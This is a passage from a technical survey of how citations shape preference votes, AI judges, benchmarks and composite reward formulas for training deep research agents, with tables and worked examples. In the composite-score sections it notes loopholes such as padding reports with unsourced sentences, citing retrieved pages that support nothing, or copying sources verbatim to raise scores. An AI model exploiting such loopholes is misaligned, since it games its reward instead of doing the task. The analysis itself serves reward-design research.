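The best-supported findings are the dislike of extra citations in SciArena and the preference for diversity in ResearchQA. The evidence is weaker for diversity in SciArena, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.5 points, and for citation count in ResearchQA, where it runs from −12.9 to just below zero.

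### Why the studies disagree about citation count

Search Arena found a clear preference for more citations, SciArena found almost none, and Hou and colleagues found a preference for fewer. Hou and colleagues used SciArena's votes, so voters' expertise can't explain why the two results differ. The most likely explanation is that Hou and colleagues accounted for diversity. Citing four more sources increases both diversity and the citation count, which had opposite effects in their results. An analysis that doesn't separate the two could easily find an effect close to zero, as SciArena did.

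Nobody seems to have run the same analysis on the Search Arena votes. Ordinary users might also dislike repeated citations, and their apparent preference for more citations might be a preference for more sources. Length explains only part of that preference, since citation count still mattered after Arena controlled for length.

Search Arena's systems did their own searching, so a high citation count could mean that a system had found more. A version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that read more search results cited more sources and won 63.9% of its contests, compared with 57.6% for the standard version. The same change made no clear difference for GPT-4o. In SciArena, both systems started from the same excerpts, so citation count couldn't reflect better search.

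The type of question probably explains less of the difference. Most SciArena questions asked for an explanation of a concept, the state of a field or its open problems. These are closer to analysis, where Search Arena's voters cared most about citation count, than to practical guidance, where they didn't. If the type of question were the main cause, researchers should have cared more about citation count than ordinary users did, but they cared less.

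The effect may also be nonlinear, although both methods assume it is linear. The first few citations could reassure a reader, while ten more could clutter the page. In the study of reader trust described earlier, one citation made readers trust an answer more, but five did not increase trust any further. Hou and colleagues excluded answers without citations, so they couldn't measure the benefit of adding a first citation.

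Expertise better explains the disagreement about irrelevant citations. A researcher who knows the field may recognise that a paper doesn't say what an answer claims, even without opening it. The best test would be to show the same answers to ordinary users and experts, changing only the citations, but none of these studies did that.

### How AI judges differ from people

Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four AI judges. Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are general-purpose models, while Skywork-Critic was trained specifically to compare answers. The researchers told the judges to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and the appropriate use of citations. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Unlike the human voters, the AI judges could not look at the cited sources.

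The table shows the results for SciArena, in percentage points per standard deviation. Brackets mark effects that could easily be due to chance.

| Judge | Citation diversity | Citation count | Length | Content the other answer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
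| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

The AI judges gave diversity about three to four times as much weight as people did. Skywork penalised extra citations far more heavily than people did, while Gemma and Qwen mostly ignored citation count. A developer who replaced Gemma with Skywork would therefore introduce a strong penalty for extra citations, even if the answers and instructions stayed the same. Neither people nor AI judges clearly preferred newer or older sources.

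The general-purpose judges also favoured longer answers, but the human voters didn't. Telling the judges to ignore length left 97% to 99% of their decisions unchanged, so developers can't assume that an instruction will remove this kind of bias.

The results for ResearchQA looked quite different.

| Judge | Citation diversity | Citation count | Mismatched references | Length | Content the other answer lacks |
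|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +11.7 | −6.5 | −10.1 | +21.4 | (−0.2) |
| Llama | +7.8 | (+0.7) | (+0.1) | +9.1 | (+1.1) |
| Gemma | +8.8 | (+1.5) | (−2.3) | +11.2 | (+2.8) |
| Qwen | (+4.4) | (−0.7) | (+0.4) | +5.9 | +7.2 |
| Skywork | (+0.3) | (−2.3) | (+1.2) | (+2.0) | (+0.7) |

Here people had the strongest preference for length, and Skywork's penalty for extra citations nearly disappeared. The same judge can evidently weigh citations differently on different sets of answers, so checking a judge on one set doesn't establish how it will behave on another.

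Hou and colleagues also report that people penalised mismatched references and the AI judges didn't. That would be a worrying gap, because a judge can spot a mismatch from the text alone. But 169 comparisons leave a lot of uncertainty. The confidence interval for people overlaps with every AI judge's for citation count, and with every judge's except Skywork's for mismatches.

### What AI judges notice in a reference list

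Correlations can't show whether citations themselves change a judge's decision, but altering the citations can. Hou and colleagues corrupted the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the rest of the answer alone. They did this in four ways, and then measured how much less often each judge chose the altered answer:

- Replacing the publication years with future years, replacing them with wrong past years, and scrambling the words in the titles each made the judges less likely to choose the answer, by between 5.9 and 20.1 percentage points.
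- Swapping the web addresses between references lowered the rate by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was clear for only two of the four judges.

The judges clearly read the reference lists, but they didn't penalise errors according to how much they matter. Swapped addresses had the smallest effect, even though they would send a reader who clicked on a reference to the wrong paper. Every judge also penalised wrong past years more than future years, although a future publication year is obviously wrong. Random past years may have made the sources look out of date, in which case the judges were reacting to apparent age and not to the error.

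Other experiments found that citations can sway AI judges even when they add nothing. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that fake references and rich formatting influenced both AI judges and people, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). Newer models have the same weakness. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with the same substance but different displays of citations. Adding sources swayed the judges more than adding other text, so length wasn't the main cause. When the judges chose the cited answer, they nearly always mentioned its sources, often calling it better supported or easier to verify.

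In one group of answer pairs whose citations differed in quality, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the worse citations 50.5% of the time. Prompts designed to counter the influence of citations cut that to 0%. The attempt to instruct judges not to favour length failed, however, so some biases respond to instructions much better than others.

Hou and colleagues recommend letting AI judges open the cited documents and giving both people and AI judges explicit criteria for citations. Either change would make the preference data depend more on whether the sources support the text. Without access to the sources, a judge can spot a missing reference or recognise a famous paper, but it usually can't tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one.

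### Testing reward models on citations

The *RAG-RewardBench* benchmark tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers written from retrieved documents, so guessing would score 50%. Jin and colleagues built it in 2024 from 1,485 pairs and ran 45 reward models and AI judges on it, all now outdated. In the pairs that test citations, the better answer is supposed to have precise, relevant citations and no excess ones.

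| Model | General helpfulness | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B, best overall | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Self-taught Evaluator 70B, best on citations | 69.8 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 64.4 |

On average, accuracy was about 10 points lower on citations than on general helpfulness. Skywork-Critic, the best model overall, later penalised extra citations heavily in the SciArena comparisons, so a good overall score is evidently a poor guide to how a judge weighs citations.

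This benchmark's correct answers are open to question because they came from four AI models rather than people. The models rated each answer's clarity and accuracy, and whether its citations were appropriate, correct and specific enough. A human annotator's judgments on 50 of the citation pairs correlated with the labels at 0.78. But when Jin and colleagues tested the same four models as judges, each matched the group's labels on only 58% to 64% of the citation pairs. One likely reason is that rating citations against detailed guidelines exposes faults that a judge misses when it only picks a winner.

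AI judges also predict researchers' preferences poorly. Zhao and colleagues tested AI judges on 2,000 SciArena votes, and the best, o3, matched the researchers' choice 65.1% of the time, well below the 82% agreement between two experts. Written criteria don't close the gap either. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), rubrics that language models wrote from a prompt alone agreed with people's choices between research reports 56% to 61% of the time. Training the models on human preferences raised this to only about 65%, so the rubrics evidently still leave out much of what people reward.

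A newer benchmark, *DeepResearch RewardBench*, pairs long research reports of similar length, so a judge can't do well just by choosing the longer one. The best AI judge, GPT-4.1, picked the better report 91.9% of the time, while none of the reward models trained to output a score got above about 68%. But the benchmark defines the better report by qualities such as comprehensiveness, insight and readability, and doesn't separately score whether the citations support the text, so a reward model could get a perfect score while ignoring citation support.

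## How do composite scores combine citation and answer quality?

Recent deep research agents are trained on weighted sums of scores, in which meeting a rubric counts two to five times as much as citing well. These published weights are a poor guide to what training rewards. When several reports on the same question cover it about equally well but differ widely in their citations, citation quality, despite its small weight, can decide which report scores highest.

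When people or AI judges pick the better of two answers, nobody sees how much citation quality affected their choice. A composite score combines several scores into one number, so developers have to choose how much weight to give each. They also have to choose the formula for combining them, which can matter as much as the weights.

### One pair of reports under different formulas

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a deep research agent with a reward that gives the rubric a weight of 0.70, citation 0.15, and three minor scores together 0.15. In the example below, two reports on the same question tie on the minor scores. Report A scores 0.80 on the rubric and 0.50 on citation, while report B scores 0.70 and 0.95. In the table, *r* is the rubric score and *c* is the citation score.

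| Form | Formula | Report A | Report B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, Dr.Credit's weights | 0.70*r* + 0.15*c* | 0.6350 | 0.6325 | A |
| Weighted sum, more weight on citation | 0.65*r* + 0.20*c* | 0.6200 | 0.6450 | B |
| Product | *r* × *c* | 0.400 | 0.665 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 2*rc* ÷ (*r* + *c*) | 0.615 | 0.806 | B |
| Gate | 1 if *r* and *c* are both at least 0.6, otherwise −1 | −1 | 1 | B |

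Moving just 0.05 of the weight from the rubric to citation changes the winner. Report A leads by 0.10 on the rubric and report B leads by 0.45 on citation, so they tie when 0.45 times the citation weight equals 0.10 times the rubric weight:

*break-even ratio = citation weight ÷ rubric weight = 0.10 ÷ 0.45 = 0.222*

Report B wins when the ratio of citation weight to rubric weight is above about 0.22. Dr.Credit's ratio is just below that, at 0.15 ÷ 0.70, or 0.214. With the rubric weight at 0.70, a citation weight of 0.156 would produce a tie.

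Dr.Credit also gives up to 0.05 for length, which can decide a comparison this close. This reward grows steadily until the report reaches a cap. If both reports were below the cap and B were longer than A by more than 5% of the cap, B would win with the original weights.

### The rewards behind three research agents

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, a different team, also trained an agent with a weighted sum. The two formulas are:

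*Dr.Credit reward = 0.70 × rubric + 0.15 × citation + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × search + 0.05 × length*

*DeepRubric reward = 0.50 × rubric + 0.20 × citation + 0.20 × format + 0.10 × search*

In both, an AI judge marks each rubric criterion from 0 to 4, and the rubric score is the weighted average of those marks, rescaled from 0 to 1. The format score measures whether the output has the required structure. The search score rises with the number of times the agent uses its search tools, up to a limit.

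DeepRubric's ratio of citation weight to rubric weight is 0.40, well above the break-even ratio. If both systems measured citation the same way, DeepRubric's formula would score report B higher, 0.54 to 0.50, while Dr.Credit's would score report A higher.

However, they measure it differently, and neither citation score measures only whether sources support the claims. In Dr.Credit, 40% of the citation score is the share of references that point to something the agent retrieved. The other 60% depends on whether the sources support the claims. Support therefore accounts for only 0.09 of the total reward, and a report could earn the other 0.06 by citing retrieved pages that support none of its claims.

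DeepRubric uses the same 60:40 split, giving a weight of 0.12 to whether citations support the text and 0.08 to their form. The form score depends on whether references are valid, whether the cited text is more than a trivial fragment, how evenly citations are spread through the report, and whether there are at least six distinct sources. The format score adds another 0.04 if the report contains any inline citations, so the form of citations has as much total weight as support.

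Both teams built on earlier work by Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, who trained an agent with rubrics that change as it learns. An AI model compares several of the agent's reports on a question and writes new criteria that separate the better ones from the worse. A criterion can have a negative weight if it describes a fault. The formula is:

*rubric score = Σ (weight × judge's mark) ÷ sum of the positive weights*

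Each mark is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose two good qualities have weights of 3 and 1, and a fault has a weight of −1. If a report gets 1 for the first quality, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the fault, its score is (3 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.625.

Shao and colleagues add rewards for citation, format and searching. Their citation reward gives 60% of its weight to support and 40% to valid references. For support, an AI judge scores each claim's citation recall and citation precision. The harmonic mean of the two is the claim's score, and the support score is the average over all claims. A claim that the judge finds partly supported by a relevant source gets 0.67, while an uncited claim that needed a source gets 0.

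Sentences that need no source get full marks, so adding them can raise a report's score. DeepRubric has the same loophole. If a report has one well-cited claim and two uncited claims that need sources, its average is 1/3. Adding three linking sentences raises the average to 2/3, although the claims are no better supported. Liu and colleagues' annotators avoided this by first removing sentences that need no source.

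### Products, harmonic means and gates

In a weighted sum with Dr.Credit's weights, one point on the rubric always counts as much as 4.7 points on citation, however well the report cites. In a product, raising the lower score by a given amount adds more than raising the higher one. For report A, raising the citation score by 0.01 adds 0.008 to the product, while raising the rubric score by 0.01 adds only 0.005. For report B, whose citation score is 0.95, raising the rubric score adds more than raising the citation score by the same amount.

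Products and harmonic means both fall to zero if either score is zero, so a system can't make up for a complete lack of citations with a thorough answer. But if the judge mistakenly gives a zero for either citations or answer quality, the system also loses all credit for the other.

Dr.Credit and DeepRubric use these methods within their citation scores, but not to combine citation scores with rubric scores. DeepRubric multiplies the share of references that are valid by the share of cited passages that aren't trivial fragments, so a report can't make up for a low share of one with a high share of the other. Dr.Credit scores each claim by the harmonic mean of how well its sources support it together and what share of them support it individually.

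Dr.Credit's version could fail on the earlier example of a sentence that credits cycling with two benefits and cites one page for each. Together, the two pages fully support the sentence. But if the judge counts only pages that support the whole sentence on their own, the individual share is zero, and so is the harmonic mean.

A gate lets a score count only if a separate condition is met. Dr.Credit uses a simple gate that sets the whole weighted sum to zero if the agent produces no final report. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses gates to balance citation quality against answer quality. Its model writes an answer, labels each citation as correct, mismatched or irrelevant to the question, then writes a corrected answer. The first answer and the correction each earn +1 if citation and answer quality both reach set thresholds, and −1 otherwise.

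The correction can also earn a second reward:

*gain reward = +1 if the correction is at least as good as the first answer on both citation and answer quality, otherwise −1*

This rule doesn't have to set how much citation quality is worth relative to answer quality, because a gain in one can't make up for a loss in the other. But a correction that changes nothing also earns +1, so Peng and colleagues require improvement in both when they select corrections as training examples.

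On ASQA, the gated method scored 43.1 for completeness and 84.9 for citation F1. CaLF, which trains a model on its own well-cited answers, scored 41.7 and 81.5 with the same 7-billion-parameter model. The two methods differ in many ways, so the gates may not explain the improvement.

Gates give no credit for getting closer to a threshold, so the threshold is hard to set. If the thresholds in the first table were 0.75 instead of 0.6, reports A and B would both get −1, and a training method that compares answers within a group would get no signal from that pair. There would also be no signal if the thresholds were so low that both reports passed.

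### Rewards for single sentences, citations and searches

A total shows the model that one answer was better than another but not which part made it better. In 2024, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, dealt with this by placing rewards where the success or failure occurred:

- For each piece of expected information, the model gets +0.2 if the answer includes it and −0.2 if not. This reward comes at the end of the answer.
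- Each sentence gets +0.2 if its cited passages support it and −0.2 if they don't. This comes at the end of the sentence.
- Each citation gets +0.2 if it helps to support its sentence and −0.2 if it doesn't. This comes at the citation itself.

They compared this with giving the model the sum of the same rewards. Both versions used LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, now an outdated model, and were trained in two stages. The table gives percentages for ASQA and ELI5.

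| Measure | Before these rewards | One total | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA completeness | 35.6 | 37.3 | 40.1 |
| ASQA citation recall | 74.8 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| ASQA citation precision | 68.0 | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| ELI5 completeness | 12.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| ELI5 citation recall | 49.7 | 55.6 | 60.9 |
| ELI5 citation precision | 45.7 | 50.6 | 60.2 |

The separate rewards did better on every measure, with identical weights. But part of the advantage came from a more careful search for training examples. Most of the difference arose in the first stage, where the version with one total reward chose the best of 16 finished answers, while the version with separate rewards kept the best candidates after every sentence. When Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, separate rewards raised citation precision on ASQA only slightly, from 70.1 to 72.4.

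Adding up rewards also changes the incentive to stop writing. When the reward is citation recall, that incentive grows as the answer becomes better supported. Under the sum, a supported sentence adds 0.2 and an unsupported one subtracts 0.2, so writing another sentence raises the reward on average whenever that sentence has more than a 50% chance of being supported, however well supported the rest of the answer is.

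Dr.Credit gives the agent extra rewards for its research steps. Each time the agent opens a web page, an AI judge checks how much the page adds to the evidence already gathered for each rubric criterion. It gives 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for partial support and 0.5 for valuable new evidence. The search that found a useful page shares its credit, and the credit for any one step can't exceed 1.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues normalise this credit and add it to the normalised reward for the finished report. They train the words of the report using only the report's reward. The full method averaged 61.7 across four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for the same training without step credit. Those benchmarks measure coverage and report quality, not whether citations support the claims, so the gain doesn't show that the agent cites better.

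### An average and the scores behind it

Evaluations can report each score separately and let readers decide what matters to them. Huang and colleagues do this, with one column each for completeness, citation recall and citation precision. But separate scores can't produce a single ranking unless one system leads on everything, and training usually needs a single number to compare answers. Combining the scores into a total meets both needs, but the total can hide large changes in the individual scores.

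AstaBench, a set of tests for AI research assistants, includes a test of questions about scientific literature. The overall score for that test is the average of rubric coverage, the relevance of the answer's content, citation precision and citation recall. The two citation measures therefore get half the weight, much more than in the training rewards. The scores below come from a comparison by Zhu, Wei and colleagues.

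| System | Coverage | Relevance | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 89.5 | 96.4 | 0 | 0 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with search | 42.8 | 92.1 | 53.7 | 40.3 | 57.2 |
| DR Tulu after 1,000 training steps | 84.8 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 training steps | 89.6 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |

Tongyi covers more than twice as much of the rubric as Qwen3-8B but ranks below it because it doesn't produce citations. If the scores were combined with a product or harmonic mean, Tongyi's overall score would be zero.

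The two DR Tulu rows show a shift in the other direction. Between 1,000 and 1,900 steps, coverage rose by 4.8 points, while citation precision fell by 2.0 and citation recall by 2.4. The overall score rose by only 0.1, so a reader who saw only that score would think the agent had barely changed.

### Why the stated weight isn't the effective weight

All three research agents train with some form of GRPO, which usually standardises the total scores of reports on the same question. A report's advantage is then how many standard deviations its total is above or below the group's average, and training reinforces reports with a positive advantage.

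The influence of each score therefore depends on its weight multiplied by how much the score varies within the group. Here are four reports with Dr.Credit's two main weights:

| Report | Rubric | Citation | 0.70*r* + 0.15*c* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.5585 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.5705 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.5745 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.5865 | +1.4 |

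The standard deviation is 0.05 for the rubric scores and 0.30 for the citation scores. Multiplying each by its weight gives 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 for the rubric and 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 for citation. Citation has the greater influence, so the ranking follows the citation scores exactly. Training would reinforce the report with the worst rubric score and discourage the one with the best, although the rubric has almost five times citation's weight.

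At the other extreme, a score that is the same for every report has no influence. Format scores probably stop varying early, once the agent learns to produce the required structure every time.

Developers can make the stated weights take effect by normalising each score separately before adding them. Zhang and colleagues did this when they rewarded a search agent for citing and abstaining. Normalisation would reverse the ranking of the four reports above, putting report 1 first. However, if the rubric scores in a group differ by only 0.01 because the judge is slightly inconsistent, normalisation makes that noise count as much as a real difference.

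Shao and colleagues also make the rubric more influential by filtering its criteria. After scoring a group of reports, they discard any criterion written during training on which every report got the same mark. Of the rest, they keep up to five with the most varied marks. This gives the training a clearer signal about content, but it also reduces citation's relative influence without changing its stated weight.

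Under the rewards from Huang and colleagues, the weight of citation relative to completeness depends on the length of the answer. For an answer that has five sentences and six citations and should contain three expected claims, the completeness reward can range from −0.6 to +0.6, while the rewards for supported sentences and useful citations can together range from −2.2 to +2.2. Citation therefore accounts for almost four-fifths of the possible variation. The researchers suspect that their model cited better than ChatGPT on ELI5 but included fewer of the expected claims partly because of too little emphasis on correctness.

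### Counting citation twice

The rubric may also reward good sourcing. Suppose a question about a medicine has a rubric with four equally weighted criteria, one of which requires the report to cite official guidance for the maximum dose. Under Dr.Credit's formula, that criterion is worth a quarter of 0.70, or 0.175. Adding the 0.15 for citation gives sourcing a total weight of 0.325, while the other three criteria have 0.525. The ratio of sourcing to content is then 0.62 instead of the stated 0.21.

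Content criteria can also overlap with citation scores. Zhu, Wei and colleagues replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible false ones. Their rubrics, built from retrieved documents, gave the original report a higher score than the altered one in 93.9% of pairs. A citation check would catch many of the same false statements because the cited sources wouldn't support them, so one error can lower both scores.

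The rubric can also work against the citation reward. An agent can raise its citation precision by copying its sources word for word. Shao and colleagues note that their evolving rubrics can come to include a negative criterion for copying, which offsets some of that gain.

Double counting isn't necessarily a mistake, since a developer may want an unsupported dose to lower the score more than an unsupported date. But a developer has to read the criteria as well as the formula to know how much citation affects the score.

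### What a weighted sum can't select

Some balanced answers can't win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights, even though no other answer beats them on both sides. Consider three answers to one question:

| Answer | Rubric | Citation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Well cited | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Let the rubric have a weight of *w* and citation a weight of 1 − *w*. The totals are:

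- thorough: 0.90*w* + 0.30(1 − *w*) = 0.30 + 0.60*w*
- balanced: 0.55*w* + 0.55(1 − *w*) = 0.55
- well cited: 0.30*w* + 0.90(1 − *w*) = 0.90 − 0.60*w*

The totals for the thorough and well-cited answers always add up to 1.20, so at least one of them is 0.60 or more, which beats the balanced answer's 0.55. The balanced answer would win under a product, a harmonic mean or a gate that requires 0.5 on both scores.

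When rubric scores are plotted against citation scores, the balanced answer lies below the line joining the other two, so no weighted sum of the two scores ranks it first. If it scored 0.65 on both measures, it would lie above the line and rank first at any rubric weight between about 0.42 and 0.58.

In group-based training, the balanced answer also gets a negative advantage at every weight, because its total of 0.55 is below the average of the three totals, which is (1.20 + 0.55) ÷ 3, or 0.583. With equal weights, training would reinforce both extremes and discourage the balanced answer.

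Whether this is a flaw depends on what readers need. If a point of citation quality is always worth the same amount of coverage, the balanced answer is worse. But for someone who must check every claim in a medical report, extra coverage can't make up for a citation score of 0.30. A gate or a product suits that reader better.

### Fixed weights and weights set for each question

Dr.Credit and DeepRubric each use the same main weights for every question, even though an answer about a medicine's dose needs sources far more than a list of gift ideas does.

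The rubric lets the balance vary by question, because each question has its own weighted criteria. In DeepRubric, a language model sets these weights between 0 and 1. Suppose the content criteria have a total weight of 3. For the medicine question, a sourcing criterion with a weight of 1 would make up 25% of the rubric. For the gift ideas, a weight of 0.1 would make it about 3%. With Dr.Credit's main weights, sourcing would have a combined weight of 0.325 for the medicine question and about 0.17 for the gift ideas.

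Using different weights for different questions causes no trouble in GRPO, which only compares reports on the same question. It is more awkward on a leaderboard, where the average would mix scores that mean different things.

Setting separate weights for each question also creates more chances for error. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues had GPT-5.1 check their automatically written pairs of questions and rubrics, it revised 91.5% of them and rejected another 7.9%. After 75 steps, agents trained on the revised pairs averaged 67.1 on three benchmarks, compared with 65.6 for agents trained without the revisions. The comparison tested the revisions as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a separate sourcing weight for each question works better than a fixed one.

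A weight can also change during training. Shao and colleagues switched their citation reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and was slowing training, then back on for the last 650 of 4,000 steps.

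## What happens when the weight on citation is changed?

Rewarding citation made answers more accurate in two experiments where the system had to find specific evidence to answer. For long reports, turning off the citation reward partway through training hardly affected answer quality. Answers got worse when the weight was too high or when wrong answers could earn credit for their citations. In an older system, a higher weight on support also made the text less fluent.

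These experiments take a lot of compute because each weight needs its own training run. Shao and colleagues used about 27,000 GPU hours over 70 days on the final run for one agent, and say that a full comparison of its minor rewards was beyond their budget.

### Credit for evidence behind correct answers

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, varied the weight directly. They trained search agents on questions that have one short answer but take several steps to solve, such as "Which novelist comes from the same town as the architect of Norway's tallest lighthouse?" Before training, a language model splits each question into criteria:

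1. The lighthouse is Norway's tallest.
2. The architect designed the lighthouse.
3. The architect comes from the town.
4. The novelist comes from the town.

To meet a criterion, the agent has to name the people, places or things in it and cite pages that support the statement. The criterion must also connect to the final answer through other supported criteria. Suppose the agent names everything correctly, but the pages it cites support only criteria 1, 2 and 4. Criterion 4 connects the novelist to the town, but nothing connects the town to the architect, so criteria 1 and 2 don't count. The evidence score is 1/4 instead of 3/4.

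An AI judge checks the criteria against all the cited pages together, up to a limit of 20. The limit stops the agent from citing everything it found, but an irrelevant citation within the limit doesn't lower the score. The score is therefore closer to citation recall than to precision.

The reward combines this score with correctness:

*reward = (1 − α) × correctness + α × correctness × relative evidence*

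Correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Relative evidence is the answer's evidence score divided by the highest evidence score among the eight answers to the same question. The weight α sets how much relative evidence matters. At α = 0.3, a correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1, while a wrong answer earns 0 however well it cites.

### Accuracy at different weights

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four different weights on citation and tested it on four sets of hard search questions. BrowseComp is the best known, and BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

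| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| α = 0 (correctness only) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 |
| α = 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 30.8 |
| α = 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 |
| α = 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 | 32.4 |

A weight of 0.3 did best on every test, beating correctness alone by an average of 8 points. On BrowseComp, accuracy dipped at 0.1 before rising, and the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 was only half a point. With so few weights tested, the best one could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5.

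Zhang and colleagues think that a high weight distracts the model from finding the right answer. This could happen through GRPO's arithmetic. Suppose five of the eight answers are correct and equally well supported, a sixth is correct but has only a fifth as much support, and two are wrong. At α = 0.3, the sixth answer scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The group's average is 0.72, so training reinforces that answer. At α = 0.5, it scores 0.60 and the average is 0.70, so training discourages a correct answer because of its weak evidence.

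When all eight answers are correct, the size of the weight α makes no difference as long as it is above zero. Their rewards differ only by α times the relative evidence, and GRPO cancels α when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Changing α from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore matters only for questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

The definition of evidence mattered about as much as the weight. Removing the rule that criteria must connect to the final answer lowered the average by 4.7 points, while raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered it by 4.2. Without the rule, the agent learned to find people and places that fit isolated statements but had nothing to do with its answer.

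### Why evidence helped the search agents

Training on correctness alone encouraged the agents to take shortcuts. They often settled on an answer that fitted the last few clues without checking the others, and they searched less as training went on. With the evidence credit, the number of searches fell at first but then kept rising.

Zhang and colleagues compared the evidence behind correct answers using BrowseComp questions that all three versions of a larger, 30-billion-parameter model had solved. These questions averaged 10.1 criteria each.

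| Version of the larger model | Pages cited | Criteria supported | Supported criteria connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Correctness only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| With evidence credit | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

After training on correctness alone, the model gave less evidence for its correct answers than it did before. A reward that ignores citation can therefore make citation worse.

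The evidence credit helped most when agents had a higher token limit than in training. Training limited each attempt to 64,000 tokens, or pieces of words, while the accuracy table comes from tests that allowed 128,000. For the smaller model, doubling the limit raised BrowseComp accuracy by 3.6 points with the evidence credit but only 1.8 points without it, since an agent that stops at the first plausible answer gains little from a higher limit.

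The evidence credit didn't make long reports less complete or harder to read either. On DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of research-report tasks, the larger model scored 39.8 for comprehensiveness with the credit and 36.1 with correctness alone. It scored 46.6 for readability with the credit and 44.9 without it. These scores come from an AI judge and don't measure whether sources support the reports.

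The experiment doesn't isolate citation, because the evidence score also rewards the agent for working through every clue. An agent might have improved nearly as much if it had been rewarded just for naming each person and place, without citing anything. The closest comparison is E-GRPO, an earlier method that rewards an agent for identifying the right people and places while it works, without requiring citations. The smaller model averaged 30.5 with that method, well below 36.6. But E-GRPO gives this credit to wrong answers instead of correct ones, which could explain much of the gap.

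Zhang and colleagues extended their own evidence credit to every answer, with the weight still at 0.3, to test the effect of crediting wrong answers. Accuracy dropped from 17.5% to 13.3% on BrowseComp and from 50.2% to 40.8% on GAIA. On all four tests, the model did worse than before reinforcement learning.

Early in training, many groups have few or no correct answers. A wrong answer with good citations can then score above the group's average, so training reinforces it. If all eight answers are wrong, standardising the rewards magnifies the small lead of the answer with the best citations, as it probably did for refusals in the abstention experiment.

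### Visual citations

Citation rewards also improved accuracy in a system that answers questions from pictures of documents. In *MCite-RL*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to retrieve an image of a page, crop it in steps until only the relevant part remains, and draw a box around the evidence for its answer.

Their reward adds separate terms for finding the right page early, answering correctly and citing well. It also has a gate that sets the total to zero if the model skips a required step. Citation has two terms, which compare a region that the model chose with the one marked in the training data:

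- *crop score = area of overlap ÷ area of the correct region*
- *box score = area of overlap ÷ total area covered by either region*

The crop score applies to the last crop before the answer, and the box score applies to the final citation. If the evidence fills a tenth of the page, a crop of the whole page gets a perfect crop score, but a box around the whole page gets a box score of 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out one part of the reward each time. The table gives results on Wiki-VISA, a set of questions about Wikipedia pages. The last column is the average box score as a percentage.

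| What they removed | Correct answers | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.00 | 36.05 |
| Crop score | 57.60 | 34.50 |
| Box score | 54.00 | 13.15 |
| Both citation scores | 54.20 | 20.56 |
| Answer reward | 53.20 | 41.65 |
| Search reward | 54.80 | 35.95 |
| Format gate | 55.20 | 33.41 |
| All reinforcement learning | 45.80 | 18.66 |

Accuracy fell by 5.8 points when both citation scores were removed from training. In one example, the model trained without them cropped the footer of a page about a regional movement in India and named the wrong leaders. The model trained with them found the paragraph on the region's revolts and answered correctly.

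However, removing the search reward or the format gate also lowered accuracy by about 5 points, so the drop isn't specific to citation. Each of these signals may help the model learn the task, or the full version may have had a lucky run. If the test has 500 questions, as scores in steps of 0.2 points suggest, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 4 points.

Citation rewards can evidently make a model's answers considerably more accurate. Even without a reward for correct answers, accuracy was 7.4 points higher than before reinforcement learning. The model had learned which part of the page to read, and reading the right part often leads to the right answer.

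The answer reward lowered citation accuracy by 5.6 points but raised answer accuracy by more than that, so it was probably worth the loss for most uses.

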